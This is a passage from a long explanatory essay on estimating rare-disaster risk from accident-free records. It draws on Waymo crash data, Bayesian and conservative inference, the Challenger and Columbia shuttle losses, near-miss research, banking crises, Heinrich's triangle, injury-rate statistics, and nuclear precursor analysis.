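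Even if the motorcyclist's death were the only one in the 271.3 million miles, the evidence about deaths would be weak. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, with a 21% chance of one or none. The national rate also fits Waymo's driving poorly, because the company's comparison covers city streets and excludes freeways. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and does not report them separately.

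The same miles provide much stronger evidence about more frequent kinds of harm. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of the expected 58. It had none in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, so its page shows a 100% reduction for each. Those three clean records should not count equally, because multiplying each city's mileage by its human crash rate gives a different number of expected crashes.

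| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Chance that human drivers would have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | about 1 in 20,000 |

Atlanta's record could easily be luck, while in Los Angeles luck is a very poor explanation.

Independent analysts broadly agree with Waymo about the more common crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, compares about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower, and it had 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, its crash rate was 4% higher. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) cautions that the comparison covers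 low-speed streets rather than highways, and average drivers rather than attentive ones.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The article concludes that Waymo could not have prevented most of the 78 crashes, and that when its cars made mistakes, they were nearly always being too cautious.

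These studies add little evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would average about half a death over the 50 million miles that IIHS examined, so a fleet with no deaths over that distance could be much safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous.

### What design evidence can add

Forecasters usually know more than the rule of three takes into account. Before the first patient received the new contrast agent, doctors knew how the old one behaved and had reason to expect the new one to behave similarly. A prior with a 50% chance that more than half of patients will react leaves out that knowledge. Winkler and colleagues argue that forecasters should include such knowledge in the prior, especially when there are no failures to learn from.

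They suppose the forecaster expects the new agent to carry the old agent's risk of 0.15%, and is 95% sure the true figure is below 0.75%. They fit a prior distribution to these two judgments and update it with the 167 clean patients. The expected risk falls to 0.022%, and the 95% bound falls to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three. They also try much weaker and much stronger priors with the same average, and the bound never rises above 0.4%.

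They also object that a pessimistic upper bound on a rate can lead to an optimistic decision. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three allows a false-positive rate of up to 3 in 13,000. At that rate, the chance that she had the disorder was only 1.8%, because a higher false-positive rate makes a false alarm more likely. With a prior based on medical experts' knowledge of the test, the chance was 5.3%, so using the upper bound as a precaution would have underestimated the danger to her.

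For machines, the prior can come from how engineers designed and checked them. Engineers who build a bridge to carry far more than its expected load have good reason to trust it under ordinary traffic. Waymo has similar evidence about deaths. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo did this research itself, and its value depends on how accurate the simulations are, but it bears directly on deaths, which Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to assess from their record alone.

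Littlewood and Strigini doubt that design evidence can justify enough confidence in complex software. Heavier loads bring a bridge closer to collapse, but software has no comparable measure of stress, since it fails on particular combinations of inputs that may look ordinary. A company's past success with a development method doesn't help much either. If a forecaster who knew nothing about the method beforehand has seen it produce an extremely reliable program in all of n attempts, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is an 8% chance that the next program falls short.

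Duplication also helps less than it seems to. If two programs each failed on one input in 10,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail on only one in 100 million. In experiments with programs written by separate teams, duplication improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. Some inputs are hard for every team, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

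Doubters have a more basic reply, which applies even when the design evidence is good. If the prior is strong enough to support a claim about rare disasters, the clean record adds little. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that must have at least an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. They look for gamma priors that would justify that conclusion after only 1,000 clean hours of testing. One already gives a 45.8% chance of a million clean hours before the test, and another gives 49.9%, so the test adds about four percentage points in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

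Design evidence can support a forecast that the operating record cannot, so the design evidence needs the scrutiny. People who cite "ten years without a disaster" are citing the weaker part of their case.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A prior can also imply things that nobody meant to claim. In the contrast-agent example, the forecaster made two modest judgments, about the average risk and its likely upper limit. But the curve that Winkler and colleagues fitted to those judgments implies a two-in-three chance that fewer than one patient in a million would react. Because the prior already gave so much weight to very low risks, 167 patients without a reaction could cut the expected risk sevenfold, although that result was likely even at the old agent's risk.

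In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues at City University London introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the beliefs they are prepared to defend. Many priors will be consistent with those beliefs. The method finds the prior that gives the least favourable forecast after the clean record, and reports that forecast.

Take an assessor who will say only that a program has an even chance of never failing. The other 50% could sit at any failure rate. If it sat at a very high rate, the clean million hours would have ruled it out, and if it sat at a very low one, the program would probably survive the forecast period anyway. The least favourable rate lies in between. Write x for the chance that a program with that rate gets through a million hours. Then

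chance of another million clean hours = (1 + x²)/(1 + x)

This is lowest when x is √2 − 1, or 0.41, which corresponds to one failure per 1.13 million hours. The forecast is then 83%, almost the same as for the forecaster who assumed one failure per million hours. The forecast for the next 9 million hours is lowest, at 60%, when the rate is one failure per 3.2 million hours, compared with that forecaster's 73%. As the period gets longer, the lowest forecast falls towards 50%, the assessor's belief before the clean million hours. The lowest forecast for the next 100,000 hours is 97%, which is why staged deployment relies on short forecasts.

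The method can also show that an assessor's stated belief is too weak for a clean record to strengthen. Suppose a regulator permits one failure per million hours, and the assessor is 90% sure that the system meets this limit but states no other belief about its failure rate. The least favourable prior consistent with that belief puts 90% of the probability exactly at the limit and 10% just above it. A clean record is almost equally likely in either case, so the assessor's confidence stays at 90% however long the system runs without a failure.

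To benefit from the record, the assessor has to claim some margin. If they are 90% sure that the rate is no more than a tenth of the limit, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at that lower rate and leaves the 10% just above the limit. After n million clean hours,

confidence that the system meets the limit = 0.9e^(−0.1n)/(0.9e^(−0.1n) + 0.1e^(−n))

The confidence rises from 90% to 95% after about 830,000 clean hours, to 96% after a million, and to 99% after 3 million. Under the rule of three, an assessor with no prior belief would need 3 million clean hours to reach 95%.

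The method protects against assumptions the assessor did not notice but cannot correct a belief that was wrong from the start. If the design evidence justified only 50% confidence in the lower rate, a million clean hours would raise the assessor's confidence to 71% rather than 96%.

It also does not make the strictest requirements practical to demonstrate. If the assessor has the same 90% belief about airliners, this time that catastrophic failures are ten times rarer than the required one per billion hours, reaching 95% confidence that the requirement is met would still take about 830 million clean hours. That is some 280 years for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft.

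## The case that long success makes organisations less safe

The rule of three and the methods built on it treat the failure rate as fixed. Some accident researchers think long success can raise it.

The bakery's van shows how far estimated risk could fall below true risk. Suppose the van's true rate of serious crashes starts at 0.1 a year and rises by 10% with each clean year, because the owner services it less often and the driver takes more chances. After ten clean years the rate is 0.26. An insurer using the gamma-Poisson model with a = 1 and b = 10 would by then have halved its estimate to 0.05, about a fifth of the true rate. About one such van in five would go ten years without a serious crash, so such misleading records would be common.

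### How precautions wear away

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents, blamed them on ordinary pressure to save money and effort. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) notes that instructions leave people a lot of freedom in how they do a job. Workers use that freedom to find easier methods, and managers push for cheaper ones. Working practice therefore moves away from exhaustion and bankruptcy and towards the limit of safe operation, which is much harder to see. People also vary their methods from day to day, and eventually one variation crosses the limit.

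Backup defences can hide the drift. In a plant with several defences, a worker who skips one check sees no ill effect while the others hold, and cannot tell that someone in another department is skipping a different one. Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. His chart of the accident includes separate decisions about extra equipment, overloaded trucks, passenger numbers, tight schedules and a transfer to a port that required a different docking procedure. Each decision made sense to the people who took it, but none of them could see the combined effect.

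In Rasmussen's account, cost pressure drives the drift and the absence of accidents keeps people from noticing it. The British psychologist James Reason treated the absence of accidents as a contributing cause. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he observed that a company can measure its output every day, but successful safety work has no visible result. After a bad accident, managers spend heavily on protection. As quiet years pass, people become less watchful, and managers begin to use the added protection to increase output, for instance by running trains faster once they have better brakes. This continues until another accident frightens them.

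The sociologist Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how an organisation's standards change through a process she called the normalization of deviance. It begins when equipment behaves in a way its designers did not expect. Engineers investigate, judge the risk acceptable and let operations continue. If nothing bad happens, they come to regard the anomaly as normal and compare the next result with it rather than with the original design, so a slightly worse result looks like a small change. Vaughan argued that NASA's managers mostly followed their own rules, and she rejected the popular view that they had knowingly gambled with astronauts' lives.

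### Challenger

Engineers assembled the Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel rocket boosters from segments and sealed the joints against hot gas with rubber O-rings. The designers expected the gas to leave the rings undamaged, but on at least seven of the first 24 flights it eroded a ring or leaked past one. Managers reviewed the damage and continued the flights.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold weather forecast for the next morning, because the rubber in the booster joints sealed less well when cold. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. A booster joint failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

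The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes how officials treated damage to the shuttle's O-rings as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge's design has failed even though it is still standing, and nobody can say how deep the next crack will be.

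Feynman found a similar decline in standards for the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine under review. NASA then applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, it limited the blades to 1,375 seconds of running time, the point at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Officials also argued that a cracked blade did not count as a failure unless it broke, and Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed by that definition.

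### What 24 successful flights supported

According to Feynman, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The 24 successes before Challenger left a 95% upper bound of 11.7%. For a single forecast of the next flight, a forecaster can borrow a prior from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who treated every chance of failure p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)^n. Averaging the chance of success, 1 − p, with those weights gives

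chance that the next attempt succeeds = ∫(1 − p)^(n+1) dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession. The chance of failure is 1/(n + 2), as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the record began. After 24 successful flights it is 1/26, or 3.8%.

| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle per flight | Chance of 24 successes at that rate |
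|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 11.7% | 5% |
| Rule of succession | 3.8% | 39% |
| Working engineers | about 1% | 79% |
| NASA managers | 0.001% | 99.98% |

Laplace's prior poorly describes what anyone believed, since it implies a 50% chance of disaster on the first flight. But the last two rows of the table do not depend on a prior. The 24 successes were likely under both estimates, and only 1.3 times as likely under the managers' as under the engineers'. The loss of the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

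Better evidence was available before the accident. Feynman reports that a range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable estimate of the failure rate for mature rockets, and that great care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two boosters, so these figures imply a risk of roughly 2% to 4% per flight from the boosters alone. NASA officials replied that rockets carrying people were different.

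The O-ring damage was also evidence about the shuttle's risk. If seven of 24 flights damaged a seal, a total risk of 1 in 100,000 required each flight with damage to have less than a 1 in 29,000 chance of destroying the shuttle. Seven such flights without a loss could not show that the chance was this low, because the same method as before gives a 95% upper bound of about one in three.

Engineers working on the NASA programme disagreed with each other as well as with managers. The manufacturer's engineers estimated the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and an outside consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

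### Columbia

NASA redesigned the booster joints and flew again in 1988. The next 87 flights all returned safely. During those flights, insulating foam kept breaking off the external fuel tank and hitting the shuttle, although the design requirements did not allow it. The board that later investigated found foam loss on more than 80% of the flights with usable images. Managers came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights, much as officials in 1986 had treated cracked turbine blades.

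NASA kept flying shuttles after a large piece of foam struck a booster in October 2002. In January 2003, another piece hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. The wing failed during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports research by management scholar Peter Madsen, who found that NASA staff were reporting few near misses when Columbia flew, and that they had recognised more when leaders emphasised safety.

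If the redesign made the shuttle a new system, 87 successful flights give an upper bound of 3.4% on the risk of failure per flight, and the rule of succession gives an estimate of 1.1%. If the risk was 1 in 100, the engineers' old figure, there was a 42% chance of 87 successes in a row, so the run was no reason to think the shuttle had become much safer than that.

The evidence for drift comes from NASA's paperwork, which recorded how officials relaxed their criteria. The two losses do not prove that the shuttle was becoming more dangerous. With a constant 1% risk per flight, there was a 31% chance of at least two losses in 113 flights, so complacency is not needed to explain the two accidents.

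Some of the shuttle's equipment improved over the same period. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of main-engine operation, and listed 13 problems from the first half of that time and three from the second. Engineers were removing faults while officials relaxed the rules for certifying the engines.

### Experiments on near misses

These accounts assume that people treat a lucky escape as a success and take more risk afterwards. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested both claims in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*.

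In the first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in each version. Participants gave the lucky manager about the same rating as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the manager whose mission failed.

In the later studies, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to choose between a safer and a riskier option. In one, participants ran the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

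That choice could be reasonable if the near misses were good evidence that the danger was small. By the rule of succession, even one success cuts the estimated chance of failure from a half to a third. But participants already had failure data, and Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This is closer to Reason's account of fading vigilance than to a forecaster learning from a clean record.

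Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes studies of floods and hurricanes in which professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions after a near miss. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, reports that pilots may misread close calls because they judge decisions by their outcomes.

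Near misses can make people more careless or more cautious. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) finds that people take more risk when they remember a near miss as a disaster that did not happen ("the storm missed us"), and more precautions when they remember it as a disaster that almost happened ("the storm nearly killed us"). *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* cites several studies of farm accidents in which farmers became more cautious after a close call, and others in which they saw less danger.

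These experiments are good evidence about individual judgement, because the researchers controlled what each group knew. They are weaker evidence about organisations, which have inspectors, written limits and people whose job is to object. A one-hour simulation is also too short to test whether people become complacent over ten years.

### A statistical test from banking

Banking crises are common enough for economists to test whether long success ends badly without starting from a list of disasters. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that calm markets encourage people to take risks that eventually cause a crisis. In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) tested this with data from 60 countries, covering 259 banking crises and going back up to 211 years.

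Danielsson and colleagues measured volatility, or how much a country's stock market moved up and down, from twelve monthly returns adjusted for inflation. They calculated each country's trend from earlier years alone, so the test used only information available at the time. They then asked whether volatility above or below trend over the previous five years predicted the start of a crisis, after allowing for income, inflation, public debt and political institutions.

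Long periods of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. When volatility had averaged one percentage point further below its trend over five years, the chance of a crisis in the following year was about one percentage point higher. That is a large difference, because a typical rich country has about a 2.7% chance of a crisis each year.

| Years of low volatility considered | Increase in the chance of a crisis, per point below trend |
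|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 points |
| 2 | 0.68 points |
| 5 | 1.01 points |
| 10 | 0.84 points |

The effect grows for several years but is smaller at ten. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that people need a few calm years to change their expectations, but stop adding risk once the calm has lasted so long that it no longer seems unusual. They also found that countries with a crisis in the past five years were less likely to have another, and think this may be because people become more cautious. Reason expected accidents to make companies more cautious too.

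In more recent data, lending rose after long calm periods in 37 countries, and financial firms in 31 countries borrowed more relative to their own capital. This is partly because banks use recent volatility to calculate how much risk they are taking, so a calm market lets them hold riskier investments without exceeding their limits.

An organisation that uses recent failures to decide how often to inspect its equipment does something similar. If it finds no faults for a year, it inspects less, and the next fault has longer to grow. The comparison with banking is weaker for dangers that don't depend on what people believe. Investors who feel safe can create the danger by borrowing more, and a whole country's investors can do so within a few years. A turbine blade cracks at the same rate whether or not its owners trust it, so their trust matters only if they run it harder, inspect it less or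 replace it later. We should therefore expect success to do more damage where safety depends on attention and optional spending than where it comes from a strong physical design.

The banking study is observational, so something else, such as a long period of cheap credit, could have caused both the calm and the crisis. And low volatility means markets had few small shocks, which is not quite the same as having no crises.

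### Organisations that stay wary

Some organisations appear to do dangerous work safely for long periods, which suggests that success does not always make people careless. In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying some of these, including US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and a nuclear power station, and called them high-reliability organisations. People in them looked for small faults, practised for emergencies, and let whoever knew most about a problem take charge, whatever their rank. In a well-known example, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent aircraft that were already flying to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and publicly commended the sailor the next day.

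Feynman found a similar group inside the shuttle programme. After programmers had checked the flight software, a separate team tried to break it, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious. The team had found only about six. The testers were still wary, but managers had recently suggested cutting the tests, arguing from this success that testing was unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

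Research on high-reliability organisations has a selection problem, because the Berkeley group chose them for their good records. Other organisations may have been equally wary and still had accidents, or been less wary and avoided them by luck. The research shows that people can stay alert through long periods without a serious accident, but not how many do or how much safer their alertness makes them.

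Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports on a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, who argue that successful organisations become complacent because they settle into established practices and stop searching for improvements. Using data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007, they found that airlines had fewer accidents after learning from their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses in which the danger was obvious. Airlines did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning. The O-ring damage had become this kind of event by 1986, after officials had grown used to it.

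Air passengers' risk of death has halved every decade since the late 1960s, which would be hard to explain if each safe decade had made airlines much more careless. Airlines may still have become somewhat less careful, but new technology, training and regulation must have more than made up for it. This is consistent with Rasmussen's account, in which safety campaigns could hold back the drift, but only while someone kept up the pressure.

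### Drift and hindsight

People usually identify drift after an accident. Sandman, in *Interpreting Near Misses*, points out that investigators then look for ignored warnings and almost always find some, while nobody catalogues the similar events that led to nothing. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019), a blog post, quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article reporting that several near misses preceded every disaster studied. Others have seen the same pattern in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. We cannot tell how much of a warning these near misses were without knowing how many occur where no disaster follows.

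Drift can make disasters more likely and still be a poor predictor of them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 chemical plants have let their standards slip, and that this doubles their yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. On average, investigators would find slipping standards at 46% of the plants that had disasters, compared with 30% of all plants. But 99.8% of the plants with slipping standards would get through the year without a disaster. An inspector who predicted a disaster at each of them would nearly always be wrong, but would still be right to demand repairs.

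Feynman examined three parts of the shuttle programme after the accident and found that standards had slipped for the boosters and the main engines, but not for the flight software. This partly answers the charge that people find drift wherever they look. Drift is still an imperfect predictor of disaster. The main engines never destroyed a shuttle in the programme's 135 flights, although NASA spent years improving them after 1986.

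## Whether few small incidents mean few disasters

Disasters are too rare for companies to track safety by counting them, so they count small incidents instead. A refinery that has never exploded can still report how many workers cut a hand or twisted an ankle last month, and a falling count looks like evidence that an explosion is becoming less likely.

Write s for the rate of small incidents and c for the chance that one of them turns into a serious failure. If every serious failure begins as one of the small incidents, then

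rate of serious failures = s × c

Suppose the bakery's van has run 40 red lights in ten years, or four a year, without a serious crash. By the rule of three, c, the chance that running a red light leads to a serious crash, is at most 3/40, or 7.5%. The upper bound on serious crashes is therefore 4 × 7.5%, or 0.3 a year. Applying the rule directly to the ten years without a serious crash gives the same bound, 3/10. Counting red lights adds nothing here because the forecaster estimated c from the same ten years. The count helps only if the forecaster knows something about c from elsewhere, such as other vans or a model of how collisions happen. It can mislead if serious crashes also begin in ways that nobody is counting.

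### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers, proposed the best-known ratio of minor to major accidents in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich also held that small and large accidents generally have the same causes, so a company that prevents the small ones should prevent the large ones too. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) treats the ratio and the shared causes as separate claims, and either could be true without the other.

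Even if Heinrich's ratio were exact, it would not predict when the next major injury will happen. If one injury in 30 is major, the chance of 30 injuries in a row without a major one is (29/30)^30, or 36%. The ratio also varies between studies. In the 1960s Frank Bird, who worked for another American insurer, found only ten minor injuries for each serious one.

Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check how he arrived at his numbers. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* breaks down 550,000 accidents into 1,666 fatal or major injuries, 48,334 minor injuries and the rest without injury. Splitting 550,000 in the ratio 1:29:300 produces almost exactly those figures, which suggests somebody calculated them from the ratio.

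The same paper then applies the ratio in reverse, assuming that 29 minor accidents and 300 harmless ones accompanied China's one known sand-casting explosion between 2001 and 2012. It estimates the frequency of explosions at 1.25 per 1,000 a year, which matches 330 accidents divided among 24,000 foundries over 11 years. The one known explosion alone gives a rate of 1 in 264,000 a year. Heinrich's ratio therefore made the estimate 330 times higher by adding 329 accidents that nobody had observed.

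### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid erupted from a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. A panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety at its US refineries.

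Process safety means keeping dangerous materials under control inside the equipment. It depends on safeguards such as level gauges, relief valves and start-up procedures, which have little to do with common injuries such as slips on stairs. A refinery can halve its injuries by issuing better boots and gloves without making a tower any less likely to overflow.

Texas City had plenty of warnings that were more relevant. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. Managers had not investigated these events. Three workers had also died in separate accidents at the site in 2004. A forecaster who counted releases would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who counted injuries.

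Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well it was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 people. Executives from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury (one that keeps someone off work).

Four months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, gas surged up a well beneath another Transocean rig, in the North Sea. As on Deepwater Horizon, the crew had replaced heavy drilling fluid with seawater after a test seemed to show that the well was sealed, but they regained control. According to the presidential commission on the oil spill, the lessons Transocean drew from this near miss never reached the Deepwater Horizon crew.

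The Deepwater Horizon disaster hardly affected Transocean's safety statistics. The company told shareholders in 2011 that, despite the deaths, 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own measures. An injury rate counts a death the same as a cut finger that needs stitches, so 11 deaths make little difference to the rate at a company with thousands of workers.

These two cases are well known because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show that injury rates are generally useless.

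### What an injury rate can measure

American companies usually report a total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, or about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. It counts injuries that need more than first aid or that disrupt someone's work. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) tested whether the rate predicts anything, using 15 years of monthly figures from ten companies in the Construction Safety Research Alliance, a group of firms and academics that funded the work.

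The researchers fitted a model to each company's past injury rates and tested how well it predicted later ones. The best model matched the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, so they call the rate 96% to 98% random. Reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data. They also found no association between changes in the injury rate and deaths.

Industry trends are consistent with that last result. CU Boulder's *A life-saving mission* reports that, according to the alliance, minor injuries had fallen over a decade but the rate of serious injuries and deaths had not. The trade magazine ENR describes a similar gap between injury and death rates in construction.

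However, the study cannot have covered as many working hours as reported. The peer-reviewed version (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) repeats the original report's total of 3.26 trillion hours. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that would take 109 million full-time workers 15 years, but the US construction industry employs only about 8 million people. If "trillion" should read "billion", the ten companies had about 109,000 workers between them, which is plausible for large contractors and utilities.

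The reported randomness also fits the smaller figure much better. Suppose each company had an injury rate of one per 200,000 hours.

| Total hours | Average hours per company per month | Expected injuries per company per month | Typical variation due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.26 trillion | 1.8 billion | 9,060 | 1% |
| 3.26 billion | 1.8 million | 9 | 33% |

Chance would hardly affect a company's injury rate at 9,000 injuries a month, but at nine a month it could easily hide any real change. This suggests a thousandfold error but does not prove one. The original report also gives the period as 17 years on its summary page and 15 in the text.

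Nobody seems to have published a correction. The US pipeline operators' association reprints the study in its guidance for gas pipeline contractors (INGAA, 2024), with "trillion worker hours" unchanged, and claims that research has "definitively discredited" the injury rate as a predictor of future safety.

A mistake in the data might change the study's results, though a misprinted total would not. The study's most useful calculations don't depend on the companies' data. They need only a number of injuries and a number of hours. Hallowell and colleagues show that one injury in 200,000 hours is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. They also compare two imaginary companies.

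| Company | Injuries | Hours worked | Injury rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | 980,000 | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
| C | 24 | 6 million | 0.8 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

Company B could look this much more dangerous by chance. If the two companies were equally safe, B would still have at least seven of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time. To report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company needs about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work from 150,000 people. For most companies, changes in the rate from one year to the next are therefore random variation.

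The finding about deaths is less certain. If the companies worked 3.26 billion hours at the construction industry's usual death rate, about 10 per 100,000 full-time workers a year, they would have had only about 160 deaths across 1,800 company-months. With so few deaths, a modest link between injuries and deaths could easily go undetected.

### Where small incidents do predict large ones

Mining data contradict the construction study. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), which uses the US mine safety regulator's records, finds that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there in a later year, though with significant caveats. One is that, according to ISHN's *The safety triangle*, the triangle appeared when researchers measured severity by working days lost to an injury, but not when they used the regulator's own categories.

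Cooper, in *Take with a large pinch of salt*, considers the mining research strong evidence that injury rates can predict deaths, but thinks the question is still open and also cites contrary evidence. A 2003 study of Australian mines reported that deaths continued while lost-time injuries fell, and an oil and gas producers' committee concluded in 2005 that injury rates were of little use for predicting major accidents.

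The studies may disagree partly because Yorio and Moore's data cover more than 25,000 sites, which probably differ in safety far more than ten large companies that joined the same research alliance. As with drivers and airlines, a safety record is more informative when the underlying risks vary more. Bad management may cause both more injuries and more deaths at a mine, without the injuries leading to the deaths. In that case, an insurer could use injury counts to choose between mines, but a manager who reduced minor injuries might not prevent any deaths.

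Linda Bellamy, a safety researcher, looked at causes more directly in *Exploring the relationship between major hazard, fatal and non-fatal accidents through outcomes and causes* (2015). She studied about 23,000 serious Dutch workplace accidents that analysts had sorted by hazard, such as falls from a ladder or releases of a dangerous substance. The share of accidents that were fatal varied widely between hazards. Bellamy concluded that smaller accidents can reveal the causes of larger ones, including major disasters, but only within the same type of hazard.

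A made-up example shows why counting different hazards together is misleading. Each year, the bakery's kitchen has 90 cuts and minor burns, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, and ten small gas leaks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance.

| | Small incidents per year | Expected fatal accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 0.0109 |
| After gloves halve the cuts and burns | 55 | 0.0105 |
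| After a repair stops the gas leaks | 90 | 0.0009 |

Gloves reduce small incidents by 45% and fatal accidents by only 4%. Repairing the gas pipe reduces small incidents by 10% and fatal accidents by 92%. An owner who judged safety by the total number of incidents would buy the gloves and might never repair the pipe.

Some companies have started to measure defences against deadly hazards directly. INGAA's guidance includes a high-energy control assessment, in which observers check whether a site has working controls against hazards that could kill. The Construction Safety Research Alliance promotes the same method in ASSP's *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026). Observers can make these checks far more often than deaths occur, so companies do not have to wait for injuries. Finding out whether sites that score well later have fewer deaths will still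 take many hours of work around these hazards.

### Counting precursors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the most developed method of estimating c. Its accident sequence precursor programme, which began in 1979, examines events that nuclear plants report. For each event, analysts enter the failed equipment into a model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed and let the reactor core melt. They class the event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

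Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how often cores melt. Suppose a group of plants runs for 1,000 reactor-years without a melted core, but has ten events that each had a 1% chance of leading to one. The chances add up to 0.1, which implies one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years. The rule of three, applied to the clean record alone, gives only an upper bound of one per 333 reactor-years. The extra precision comes from the model's figures for the remaining defences, so the estimate is only as accurate as those figures.

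Events at two plants show how closely a precursor can resemble the accident that follows. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misjudged how much water the reactor held and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and operators there made the same mistake. That reactor had been running close to full power, and about half of its core melted.

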